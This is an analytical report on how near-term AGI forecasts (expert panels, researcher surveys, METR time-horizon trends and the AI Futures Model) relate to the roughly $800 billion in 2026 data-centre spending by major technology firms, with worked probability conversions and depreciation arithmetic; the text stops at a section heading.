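# Near-term AGI forecasts and AI investment decisions

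## What is being forecast and what is being bought

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Five American technology companies are on course to spend roughly $800 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres for AI, and have signed contracts for much more spending that would be expensive to cancel. Yet credible estimates of the chance of AGI within about five years range from 1% to more than 50%.

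Some of these people may be badly wrong, or the spending may depend on AGI less than the talk around it suggests. To tell which, we need to know what event each forecaster is predicting and what the companies are buying.

### One name, several events

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions of AGI and closely related concepts. Some require only that a machine do most economically valuable work as well as a person, while others require change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Most of the forecasts that investors hear use one of three wordings.

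The most exact definition of AGI in these forecasts comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveys a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts). It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a 90th-percentile professional, at the 2025 standard, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The panellists forecast whether more than half of the panel will vote that such a system exists, and that vote may come some time after the system does.

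Surveys of AI researchers use the term "high-level machine intelligence" instead, but define it in two ways. In an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, it meant machines able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. In the larger surveys by Katja Grace and colleagues, it means machines that do every task, including plumbing and surgery, better and more cheaply than human workers.

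Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, prefers to avoid the term AGI. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* instead describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". By this it means a model that is smarter than Nobel laureates in most relevant fields, works alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies, each at least ten times human speed.

| | Panel's AGI | High-level machine intelligence (Grace surveys) | "Country of geniuses" |
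|---|---|---|---|
| Human yardstick | 90th-percentile professional | Human workers | Nobel laureates |
| Range of work | 90% of non-physical tasks in each desk occupation | Every task, physical ones included | Most intellectual fields, through a computer |
| Price condition | At most five times human cost | Cheaper than humans | None |
| On sale? | Required | Not required | Not required |

These definitions cannot be ranked from easiest to hardest to meet. Amodei's country could exist inside one company, at a ruinous price, and fail the panel's test because it has no price list. It could also exist for years before the researchers' question is settled, because that requires a good enough robot. Wording alone also changes forecasts a lot. In the 2023 researcher survey, as Sarma and colleagues report, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence, which covers every task, and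 2116 for "full automation of labor", which covers every occupation. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, but their median answers are 69 years apart. People who share a definition, an employer and a set of data also disagree widely, so clearer definitions would narrow the range of estimates but not eliminate it.

### The forms a forecast takes

The same belief can be expressed as several numbers that sound quite different. The panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that the vote goes in favour of AGI before 2100, which is a chance by a date. The median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, but both of these forecasts are conditional on AGI arriving this century.

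Anyone who drops the condition gets the wrong date. Multiplying through, the chance by 2039 is 0.80 × 0.25, or 20%, and the chance by 2050 is 40%. Even odds come only in the later 2050s. (This treats the panel's medians as one person's beliefs, which they are not, but it is close enough to show the size of the slip.)

For an investment that wears out, the handiest form is the annual hazard: the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. With a constant hazard *h*, the chance of arrival within *n* years is

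1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ.

At a constant hazard, a 20% chance over the roughly thirteen years to 2039 is about 1.7% a year, or about 8% over five years. The same panel figures imply a higher hazard, about 2.6% a year, between 2039 and 2050. If the hazard is already rising before 2039, the chance over the next five years is less than 8%. A median of 2050 is compatible with almost any small near-term probability. By the same arithmetic, a 1% chance over five years is a hazard of 0.2% a year, and an even chance over five years is a hazard of about 13% a year.

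Economists tend to build the hazard form into their models. For instance, *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) assumes that productivity in the AI sector has some probability of jumping each year, and examines how much a firm should build before it knows whether the jump will come.

Conditional forecasts can also guide decisions, but the survey question doesn't help with this. Sarma and colleagues point out that a decision-maker learns little about what to do from a bare 20% chance of some event, and they recommend asking "what happens if" questions. A data-centre owner would want at least two forecasts, one of what the building earns if AGI comes in a given year and one of what it earns if AGI doesn't come.

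### From capability to a return

A forecast that AGI will arrive in 2030 could be correct without the owner of a data centre making any money from it. The forecast covers only the arrival of the capability. For AGI to pay for the data centre, customers also have to adopt it, the AI company has to keep some of the value its product creates, and the owner has to collect a share before the data centre wears out.

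The chances multiply, each one assuming the earlier steps have gone well. For example, with invented figures of 30% for AGI within five years, 50% for quick adoption, 60% for capture and 70% for payment in time, the combined chance is about 6%. Doubling the AGI estimate would raise it by only about six percentage points.

How long adoption takes is disputed. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across whole sectors, according to research reviewed by Sarma and colleagues. But they also note that software spreads through the cloud almost at once (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months) and that a capable enough system might help with its own roll-out. Because adoption could be slow, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. The panel's definition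 covers a small part of adoption, since it requires a product on sale and caps the price. But the cap is high enough that a system costing five times as much as an accountant would qualify, and few firms would buy it to replace their accountant.

A separate problem is that a laboratory that builds AGI may not keep much of the gain. If several laboratories reach AGI within months of one another, competition could push the price down towards the cost of running the models, and customers would keep most of the gain. Suppliers could also take a large cut. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) describes the main parts of the hardware industry as oligopolies with high margins, and chip manufacture as the hardest of them to enter. As long as the customer has the money, a data-centre owner can protect itself with a take-or-pay contract, under which the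 customer pays for capacity whether or not it uses it.

A data centre does not necessarily need AGI to cover its costs. Today's models already have paying users, and that income depends only on the later steps of the chain. In *Follow the CAPEX*, a quarterly tally of the spending, Fitzgerald (2026) counted no mentions of superintelligence in the latest results from Amazon or Google's parent, Alphabet. Amazon's management talked about growth in its cloud business.

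### Chips, buildings and power

The money goes on servers, data centres and power, which have very different lives. Alphabet put about 65% of its third-quarter technical investment into servers and networking equipment, according to results quoted by Fitzgerald, and it generally writes these off over six years. The other 35% went into data centres, which have lives of 7 to 40 years. Companies often secure power through long contracts, and they usually measure the size of data centres by their power in gigawatts (billions of watts).

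A chip may not earn good money for the full six years of its accounting schedule. Carpinelli and colleagues acknowledge that better chips arrive constantly and that heat may wear out the old ones early. But they also point out that owners can move older chips to less demanding work, and that the payback is quick at current rents. A modern rack with 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million to deploy, including buildings and cooling, and the server rack itself is roughly two thirds of that. Cloud companies quote $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year to rent one, while running it costs perhaps $0.2 million a year. At those rents, the rack pays for itself within about a year.

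That sum assumes full occupancy at list prices, and large customers negotiate. If both the price and the occupancy were half as high, starting from the lower rent, payback would take about three years before interest and tax. That is still within a six-year life, but leaves much less room for a bad year. So far the market has been stronger than that. ChannelNews' *Oracle : croissance de 30% au premier trimestre* reports Oracle's statement that customers renewed, or others took over, every AI chip whose contract came up, at an average premium of 20% over the old contracts. But Oracle also says that demand exceeds its capacity, and old chips hold their price well in a shortage, so the renewals don't show how they would do in a glut.

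Buyers usually have to allow one to two years between ordering capacity and using it, and some commitments are made much further ahead. Wachter and Wachter found that Microsoft's leases on sites not yet open grew from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026, with start dates from fiscal year 2026 to 2031. Meta will begin paying rent on large sites in Texas and Louisiana in 2028 and 2029. Delays are common. Microsoft has just cut $5 billion from its 2026 spending because outside suppliers were late with capacity.

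The same AGI forecast can favour investing in a data centre's building but not in its servers, because the servers are retired sooner. A company that orders servers in December 2026 and switches them on in mid-2028 will retire them in mid-2034 if they last six years. If AGI arrives in 2032 and customers need three years to reorganise their work around it, the income will arrive in 2035 and go to whoever owns the next generation of chips. The building may have decades left and can house those chips.

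### Who buys, and how much

Cloud companies do most of the buying. Carpinelli and colleagues cite an estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold about 65% of the world market for rented computing. Meta, by contrast, builds mainly for its own products. AI laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic own few large data centres and rent most of their compute (the computing capacity that trains and runs their models). Specialist data-centre firms such as CoreWeave, Crusoe, IREN and Lambda build capacity and sell it, often to the cloud companies.

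The usual measure of AI investment is capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. Wachter and Wachter compiled capex figures for the five biggest spenders from company filings and forecasts. The last column gives the companies' own plans as of autumn 2026.

| Capex, $ billions | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, forecast in June | 2026, latest plans |
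|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 83 | 132 | 200 | about 220 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 44 | 65 | 175 | about 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 |
| Oracle | 5 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 56–95 (see below) |
| Total | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | about 775–835 |

Oracle's spending is hard to compare with the other companies' because its financial year ends in May. It spent about $55.7 billion in the year to May 2026 and plans to spend $90 billion to $95 billion the following year, according to the International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *ORCL Stock Soars 7% After-Hours* splits the planned amount into $70 billion of capex and $20 billion to $25 billion of advance payments for components. Whichever of these figures is used, the five companies are running ahead of June's figure of $755 billion.

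Murugaboopathy (2026) calculates in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* that the five companies spent $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. Their spending exceeded their operating cash flow, which was $542.9 billion, for the first time in records going back to 2011. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) puts the latest quarter alone at $230.4 billion, an annual rate of over $900 billion. Only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash, while the others drew on reserves or raised money.

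Wachter and Wachter put the June forecast at 2.4% of American GDP, against about 1.5% at the height of the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s. The comparison is rough because it measures worldwide spending against one country's output. They estimate $1,090 billion for 2027, although no company had issued formal guidance for that year when they wrote. Amazon and Alphabet have since said they expect to spend considerably more in 2027 than in 2026.

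Capex is an imperfect measure of what the companies have risked. It includes Amazon's warehouses but leaves out the specialist firms, which together with Elon Musk's xAI spent about $38 billion more in 2025. When a cloud company rents from one of those firms, the payment counts as a running cost rather than capex. Builders also don't fund all of their capex themselves. Customers' prepayments covered $11.4 billion of the $28.5 billion that Oracle spent in its latest quarter, according to CNA's *Oracle tops estimates as AI demand tempers cash-burn fears*.

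The larger omission is money committed but not yet spent. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments and another $152 billion in other obligations and leases that had not begun. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports the total from the company's filing as $1.08 trillion, with payments running past 2031. Part of it is for energy, and part is for equipment that Alphabet will resell to customers. Even so, the total is more than five times the company's expected capex this year, and some payments are due after the five-year window of a near-term AGI forecast ends.

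## Surveys and expert panels

Alphabet will still owe some of those payments in the early 2030s, so an investor would want to know the chance of AGI by then. The main expert surveys mostly report a median date instead, often in the 2040s or 2050s. Converting that date into a chance of AGI within five years requires assumptions that heavily affect the result.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

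The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists, policy researchers, industry leaders, superforecasters and the general public. According to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the panel is due to run for three years, long enough to track how the same people's views change.

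Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, produced the AGI forecasts described earlier. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI this century and, if it does come, a 25% chance by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. The middle half of the forecast therefore covers 26 years. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance this century, but their median year was 2047. Their earlier date is mildly surprising, because in previous waves the institute found that when the two groups disagree, the experts usually expect more progress. However, the three-year difference is small given how wide the ranges are.

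The panellists are forecasting a vote by the panel, so their dates depend partly on how readily they expect their colleagues to agree that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute also defines AGI in a footnote as a commercial system that beats the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. The main definition is more exact and is the one to use, but the second definition is another reason not to read much into a gap of two or three years.

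The panel has since moved on to other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers wave 9, on catastrophes, cybercrime and democratic backsliding, and its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers wave 10, on benefits. The spring figures are still the ones to use for AGI dates.

Wave 8 also included a question on how large AI's impact would be by 2040. On its scale, Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters with those they had given nine months earlier. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of the participants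 had moved by no more than one level. If opinion has kept moving at that pace, the panel would now give only somewhat earlier AGI dates than it did in the spring.

On the same question, experts gave an average 35% chance that AI would reach Level 9 or 10 by 2040, whereas the panel's medians imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The gap may arise partly because some experts expect AI to matter as much as agriculture without passing the AGI test. A minority with very high forecasts could also account for much of it, since the first figure is an average and the second comes from medians.

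### A vote share reported as a probability

LEAP's first wave described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. The institute announced that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance, which once seemed to be the number an investor needs.

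The question asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The answer is a forecast of a vote share, which can differ greatly from the forecaster's own probability for the scenario. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. Her best answer is 0.10 × 90% + 0.90 × 15%, or about 23%. That matches the published figure, but it is more than double the probability she gives to rapid progress.

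Readers pointed out the mistake on a discussion forum, and the institute corrected both its report and its launch post. In the corrected version, the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". That wording is accurate, but the figure can't be converted into a probability without knowing how each respondent expected the other panellists to answer. Some respondents probably misread the question too, and at least one said so, so the published average may mix probabilities with vote shares.

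The scenarios also assumed substantial progress. Even in the slow one, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. A co-author of the report, not speaking officially for the institute, replied that "best matching" also covers progress slower than the slow scenario. That is a fair reading, but a respondent who sees such a scenario labelled "slow" may still raise her idea of normal progress.

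Wave 8's AGI question doesn't have the main fault, because respondents give a probability. However, it is only the probability that more than half of the panel will vote in agreement.

### From a date to a five-year chance

The earlier conversion multiplied two of the panel's medians to get a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, then spread that chance evenly over the years to 2039 to get about 8% within five years. Both steps are open to question.

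Take the even spread first. If the hazard varies, the chance of arrival by some date is

1 − exp(−*H*),

where *H* is the hazard added up over all the years until then. A 20% chance by 2039 fixes *H* at about 0.22 but leaves its timing open. These four patterns all give the same 20%:

| Hazard between now and 2039 | Chance within five years |
|---|---|
| Rises in a straight line from zero | 3% |
| Rises in a straight line from 0.8% to 2.6% a year | 6% |
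| Constant at 1.7% a year | 8% |
| Twice as high in the first five years as in the next eight | 12% |

The panel's later dates fit the second row better. They imply a hazard of about 2.6% a year between 2039 and 2050 and about 2.7% between 2050 and 2065, so the hazard seems to start low, rise, and then level off. To reach 2.6% by 2039 and average 1.7% until then, it must start at about 0.8%.

A reasonable argument supports the last row too. If progress depends on spending that can't keep multiplying, AGI is most likely to arrive while spending is growing fastest, and the hazard falls once that growth slows. The panel's medians don't show this pattern, but some panellists may well expect it.

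The other difficulty is that multiplying two medians doesn't give the median of the products. Three invented forecasters show how far apart the answers can be:

| | AGI this century | By 2039, if it comes | By 2039, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 95% | 60% | 57% |
| Forecaster B | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Forecaster C | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Median | 80% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Mean | 75% | 32% | 26% |

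The medians in the first two columns are the panel's own figures, and their product is 20%. But the median forecaster here gives AGI by 2039 only a 12.5% chance, and the average across the three forecasters is 26%. An investor who thinks each forecaster is equally likely to be right should use the average, because an investment's expected return depends on the average probability. Forecaster A's view then has a large influence on the decision, though it barely affects the medians.

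Panellists in wave 4 disagreed widely about how well AI would solve hard programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports their forecasts of the best AI's score on a test of such problems by the end of 2030. The median expert expected 33%, while a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60%.

About 6% over five years is thus a fair estimate for a typical LEAP expert. The panel's average is probably higher, perhaps well above 10%, but the institute would have to combine each person's two answers before it could calculate that average.

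### The survey of AI researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. It ran its fourth survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio (2026), the team sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at six leading conferences and journals in 2023, received 2,052 replies (10%), and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

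Some researchers estimated when there would be a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence exists. Others estimated when every occupation could be automated.

| Year of survey | Respondents | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence | Even chance that all occupations can be automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

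The first date hardly moved in the six years after the 2016 survey, which put it at 2061. It then moved 12 years earlier in a single year, around the time ChatGPT appeared, and another five years earlier the following year.

Assuming a constant hazard from the end of 2024, an even chance by 2042 implies about 3.8% a year, or about 18% over five years. An even chance by 2098 implies about 0.9% a year, or just under 5% over five years. A constant hazard fits these questions fairly well. The combined forecast in the 2023 survey gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, which implies roughly 2.6% a year before 2027 and 2.9% a year after it.

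So a single survey of one profession supports a near-term chance of either 18% or 5%, depending on whether the question is about tasks or occupations. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the later date also covers economic deployment. But the question is about when occupations could be automated, and the survey's wording, as reproduced in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), includes the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Respondents may have considered adoption anyway, or the word "occupation" may have made them picture a whole person at work, who is harder to imagine replacing. Portfolio reports that the survey team considers the reason for the 56-year gap unclear.

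The researchers' forecast is also hard to reconcile with LEAP's. High-level machine intelligence includes physical work, so in that respect it should be harder to achieve than LEAP's AGI. Yet the researchers' date implies a five-year probability about three times as high as LEAP's. Some of the gap comes from differences in the questions. The researchers' question doesn't require a product on sale or a vote, and respondents had to assume that science continues without major disruption. The two surveys also polled different people. Still, a harder event should not be three times as likely as an easier one, so investors should allow for errors of at least this size in any probability taken from a survey.

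A response rate of 10% is less of a problem than it looks. *FAQ*, Grace's defence of the survey's methods, cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found rates of around 10% to be normal for invitation lists of more than 20,000 people. The team pays respondents and sends reminders, and it keeps the invitation vague so that people with strong views on AI's dangers have no special reason to take part. In 2023 it also looked up the backgrounds of many people who had not replied. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as researchers overall, and they expected high-level machine intelligence sooner, so a balanced sample would have given an earlier date.

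Portfolio notes that AI companies now publish less at the six venues, so the survey probably under-represents their researchers, another group that forecasts early dates. They are the most likely to have seen unreleased models, but they also have a financial interest in the answer.

The delay in publication is harder to excuse, because the 2024 results were about 21 months old when they appeared. Until then, the latest large survey available was from 2023, and that is the one Sarma and colleagues found when they reviewed the field in early 2026. An investor who reads "2042" today is reading an opinion from December 2024. The two previous surveys suggest that researchers asked now would give an earlier date, but how much earlier is unclear because the changes between surveys have been uneven. Grace recommends treating the forecasts as "rough estimates" that need further analysis, and not acting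 on the exact numbers.

### A looser definition

Other respondents expect AGI much sooner. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports on Cybernews's online poll of 103 researchers, which ran from 1 to 9 October 2026. In the poll, 66% thought that AGI had arrived or would arrive within five years: 22.3% thought it already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years.

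This poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. It set no price limit and did not require the system to succeed in every occupation. The definition may explain only part of the difference, because the sample was also small and the poll took place five months after LEAP's wave 8. The 66% is a share of respondents, so it could include both people who think AGI within five years is 55% likely and people who are certain of it.

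The 22.3% is the most useful figure in the poll for an investment decision. If AGI in this sense already exists, its arrival did not by itself transform anyone's revenue, and the cloud companies' latest accounts show roughly all of its effect so far. An investor who wants a probability for a cash-flow model needs a definition tied more closely to what customers will pay for.

Playtech also reports that 52.4% of the researchers thought AGI still needs a fundamental breakthrough. Only about a third placed AGI more than five years away, ruled it out or gave no date. At least roughly a fifth of the sample must therefore expect AGI within five years while also thinking it needs a breakthrough. Because nobody can schedule that breakthrough, their forecasts are a poor basis for ordering equipment two years ahead.

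### Growth under each scenario

Even a good forecast of when AGI will arrive can't be used on its own to estimate how much money it would bring in. Surveys can get closer to an estimate by asking how likely each speed of AI progress is and what would happen to the economy at that speed. In a study that ran in 2025 and 2026, economists, AI professionals, superforecasters and the American public answered questions of this kind about economic growth, productivity, employment and inequality.

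The study illustrates the value of this approach with two made-up forecasters. The first gives rapid AI progress a 40% chance and expects the economy to grow by 8% a year if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. The second gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't. Weighted by these probabilities, the first forecaster's expected growth is 4.4% a year and the second's is about 2.8%.

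Nearly all of the gap between the two forecasts comes from the forecasters' different estimates of the chance of rapid progress, not from different views of what AI does to the economy. If the first forecaster accepted the second's 10%, the first's overall forecast would drop to 2.6%, slightly below the second's. To settle the disagreement, they should watch what AI systems can do. If they had agreed on the 10% and disagreed about growth, they would learn more from adoption and prices.

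Some groups in the study were too small to support strong conclusions. The researchers sent about 2,200 invitations to people at AI companies, but only 27 are in the sample, so each person accounts for almost 4% of the group. They invited nearly 600 AI-policy researchers, of whom 24 are in the sample. They recruited the 38 superforecasters through contacts from earlier projects.

In wave 4 of LEAP, from November and December 2025, the median expert expected the world's data centres of at least 100 megawatts to total 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 gigawatts in 2024. Superforecasters expected 86 gigawatts. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the experts' figure falls within the International Energy Agency's projected range of 62 to 108 gigawatts.

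The panel's forecasts imply that capacity will grow about two and a half times in six years, although its typical expert gives AGI only about a 6% chance over the next five. The panellists evidently don't think construction depends on AGI arriving on time, but they disagree about what it does depend on. In their written explanations, some attributed the rapid construction and high company valuations to a bubble, while others expected better AI agents to bring in much more revenue without more staff.

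## Forecasts from measured trends

Another way to forecast when AGI will arrive is to measure what AI models can do, estimate how fast that is improving, and calculate when it will reach a level that counts as AGI. The calculation is simple, but choosing the level is hard. This method currently gives much earlier dates than the surveys do.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The measurement forecasters use most is the time horizon, from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This length indicates how hard the task is for a person, and the model typically finishes several times faster.

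METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It then runs the AI model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

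Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon, *h*, is the value of *t* at which the chance of success is one half.

A model with a two-hour horizon has about even odds across two-hour tasks as a group, but its odds vary from task to task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, it solved about a third on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

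Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. They added longer tasks because METR considered its earlier set unreliable above 16 hours. Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that one model's margin of error under the earlier tests ran from 5 to 66 hours.

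### From 27 hours to a month

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, or 167 hours a month. To find when the horizon will reach a working month, multiply the doubling time by the number of doublings needed:

3.6 × log₂(167/27) = 3.6 × 2.63 ≈ 9.5 months.

Counting from the date of METR's update, that is early September 2027. Servers that a company orders today may not be running by then.

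Errors in the measured horizon don't move this date much. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error in the human times could make horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, which would shift the date by a little over four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

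The choice of years affects the forecast more. In January, METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 196.5 days over its whole record but 130.8 days from 2023 onwards. At the slower rate, AI would be able to complete month-long tasks in April 2028.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then get steadily harder. Increasing a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours. A trend line that includes the years when models progressed through the easier range may be too steep to predict later progress.

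### What a month-long horizon leaves out

A model with a 167-hour software horizon would match skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work only if several other things were true:

- It succeeds far more often than half the time. Horizons at an 80% success rate are much shorter: about four hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, according to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.
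- Its skill carries over from software, machine learning and cybersecurity to law, accounting, management and other desk work. METR expects horizons to differ across economically valuable tasks by several orders of magnitude.
- It copes with messy work. METR's tasks have answers that a computer can score. As Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out, they also involve no other agents and rarely punish a mistake.
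- It can pick up what an established employee knows. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers who have little or no background in the project.
- To meet the LEAP panel's definition, it is on sale and costs no more than five times as much as a human worker.

Some of these gaps would mean shorter delays than their size suggests. If horizons in accounting are a hundred times shorter than in software but double at the same pace, accounting is 6.6 doublings, or about two years, behind. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from different starting levels.

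The larger risk is that growth is slower on tasks whose answers are hard to check, because current training methods work least well on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgement from METR's November update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

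Figures from real work also suggest a later date. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Putting METR's curve through each month's pair of results gives rough horizons for OpenAI's own research:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
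|---|---|---|
| 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon barely changed. At that pace, the 50% horizon would reach one working month in spring 2029, more than a year and a half later than METR's trend implies.

Two results a month are little evidence, and an 80% success rate is well outside their range. But Naam also estimates about 16 minutes for OpenAI, using the company's fuller data and allowing for ambiguous or impossible tasks. The figure for Google is about nine minutes.

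OpenAI's estimate of two hours and METR's of 27 probably differ partly because they count different people's time. An expert who knows a project may finish up to ten times faster than METR's testers, which could explain most of the gap at 50% success. It can't explain the gap at 80%, where Naam finds that estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times too long. The 80% figure may matter more to a data-centre owner, since customers will pay less for work they have to check and often redo.

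### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, founded. Its AI Futures Model tries to represent what causes the trend, in five steps:

1. Project the inputs, which are compute for training and experiments, and researchers' labour. The December 2025 version allows for power shortages, slow data-centre construction and limited chip supply, as the Japanese technology editor 一色, in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, explains.
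2. Estimate algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more out of the same chips. Researchers and experiments produce these methods, and each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last.
3. Combine compute and better methods into one measure of "effective compute", and use METR's time horizons to estimate what a given amount of it can do.
4. Find the date of the "automated coder", a system that can do an AI company's software development almost without people.
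5. Add AI's own contribution to research. Better models speed up research, which produces the next models sooner.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, reduces the last step to one equation and fits it to the project's worked example:

pace of progress = *φ*(*F*) × (research compute)^½

The term *φ*(*F*) measures how productive research is with the help of a model of capability *F*. It rises tenfold between the automated coder and an AI that outperforms top experts. Because compute is raised to the power of one half, doubling it speeds up research by only about 41%. With compute doubling every six months, moving from the first milestone to the second takes 18 months.

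The forecasters don't know the true value of each input, so they give it a range. A computer picks a value from every range, calculates a date, and repeats this many times. If the automated coder appears by 2030 in 40% of the runs, the model's probability of it appearing by then is 40%.

The time-horizon trend can serve as a miniature example, using three doubling times from METR and three guesses at the software horizon that would amount to AGI:

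| Horizon needed for AGI | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | September 2027 | October 2027 | April 2028 |
| One working year | October 2028 | February 2029 | March 2030 |
| Ten working years | September 2029 | April 2030 | January 2032 |

If all nine cases are equally likely, the median date is February 2029 and the chance of AGI within five years is eight in nine, or 89%. The typical LEAP expert puts that chance at about 6%. Much of the difference arises because the table has no row for the possibility that no software horizon, however long, amounts to AGI. An investor who gives that possibility a 50% chance, and sees no other route to AGI in those five years, would halve the 89%.

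The December 2025 version of the full model gave central dates of May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). AGI in the usual sense would probably arrive between those dates.

Kokotajlo's own dates have moved a long way, both earlier and later. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises it as a scenario in which AI passes human level in mid-2027 and becomes superintelligent by early 2028. The group presented 2027 as the most likely year. If the forecast has a long tail of late dates, that year can be well before the year by which the odds reach 50%.

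By January 2026 the group expected AI to program autonomously in the early 2030s and become superintelligent around 2034, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. In November 2026 Mother Jones quoted Kokotajlo as saying "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". The estimate had moved about four years later and then back in roughly 20 months. Alphabet depreciates its servers over more than three times that period.

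### Is AI speeding up AI research?

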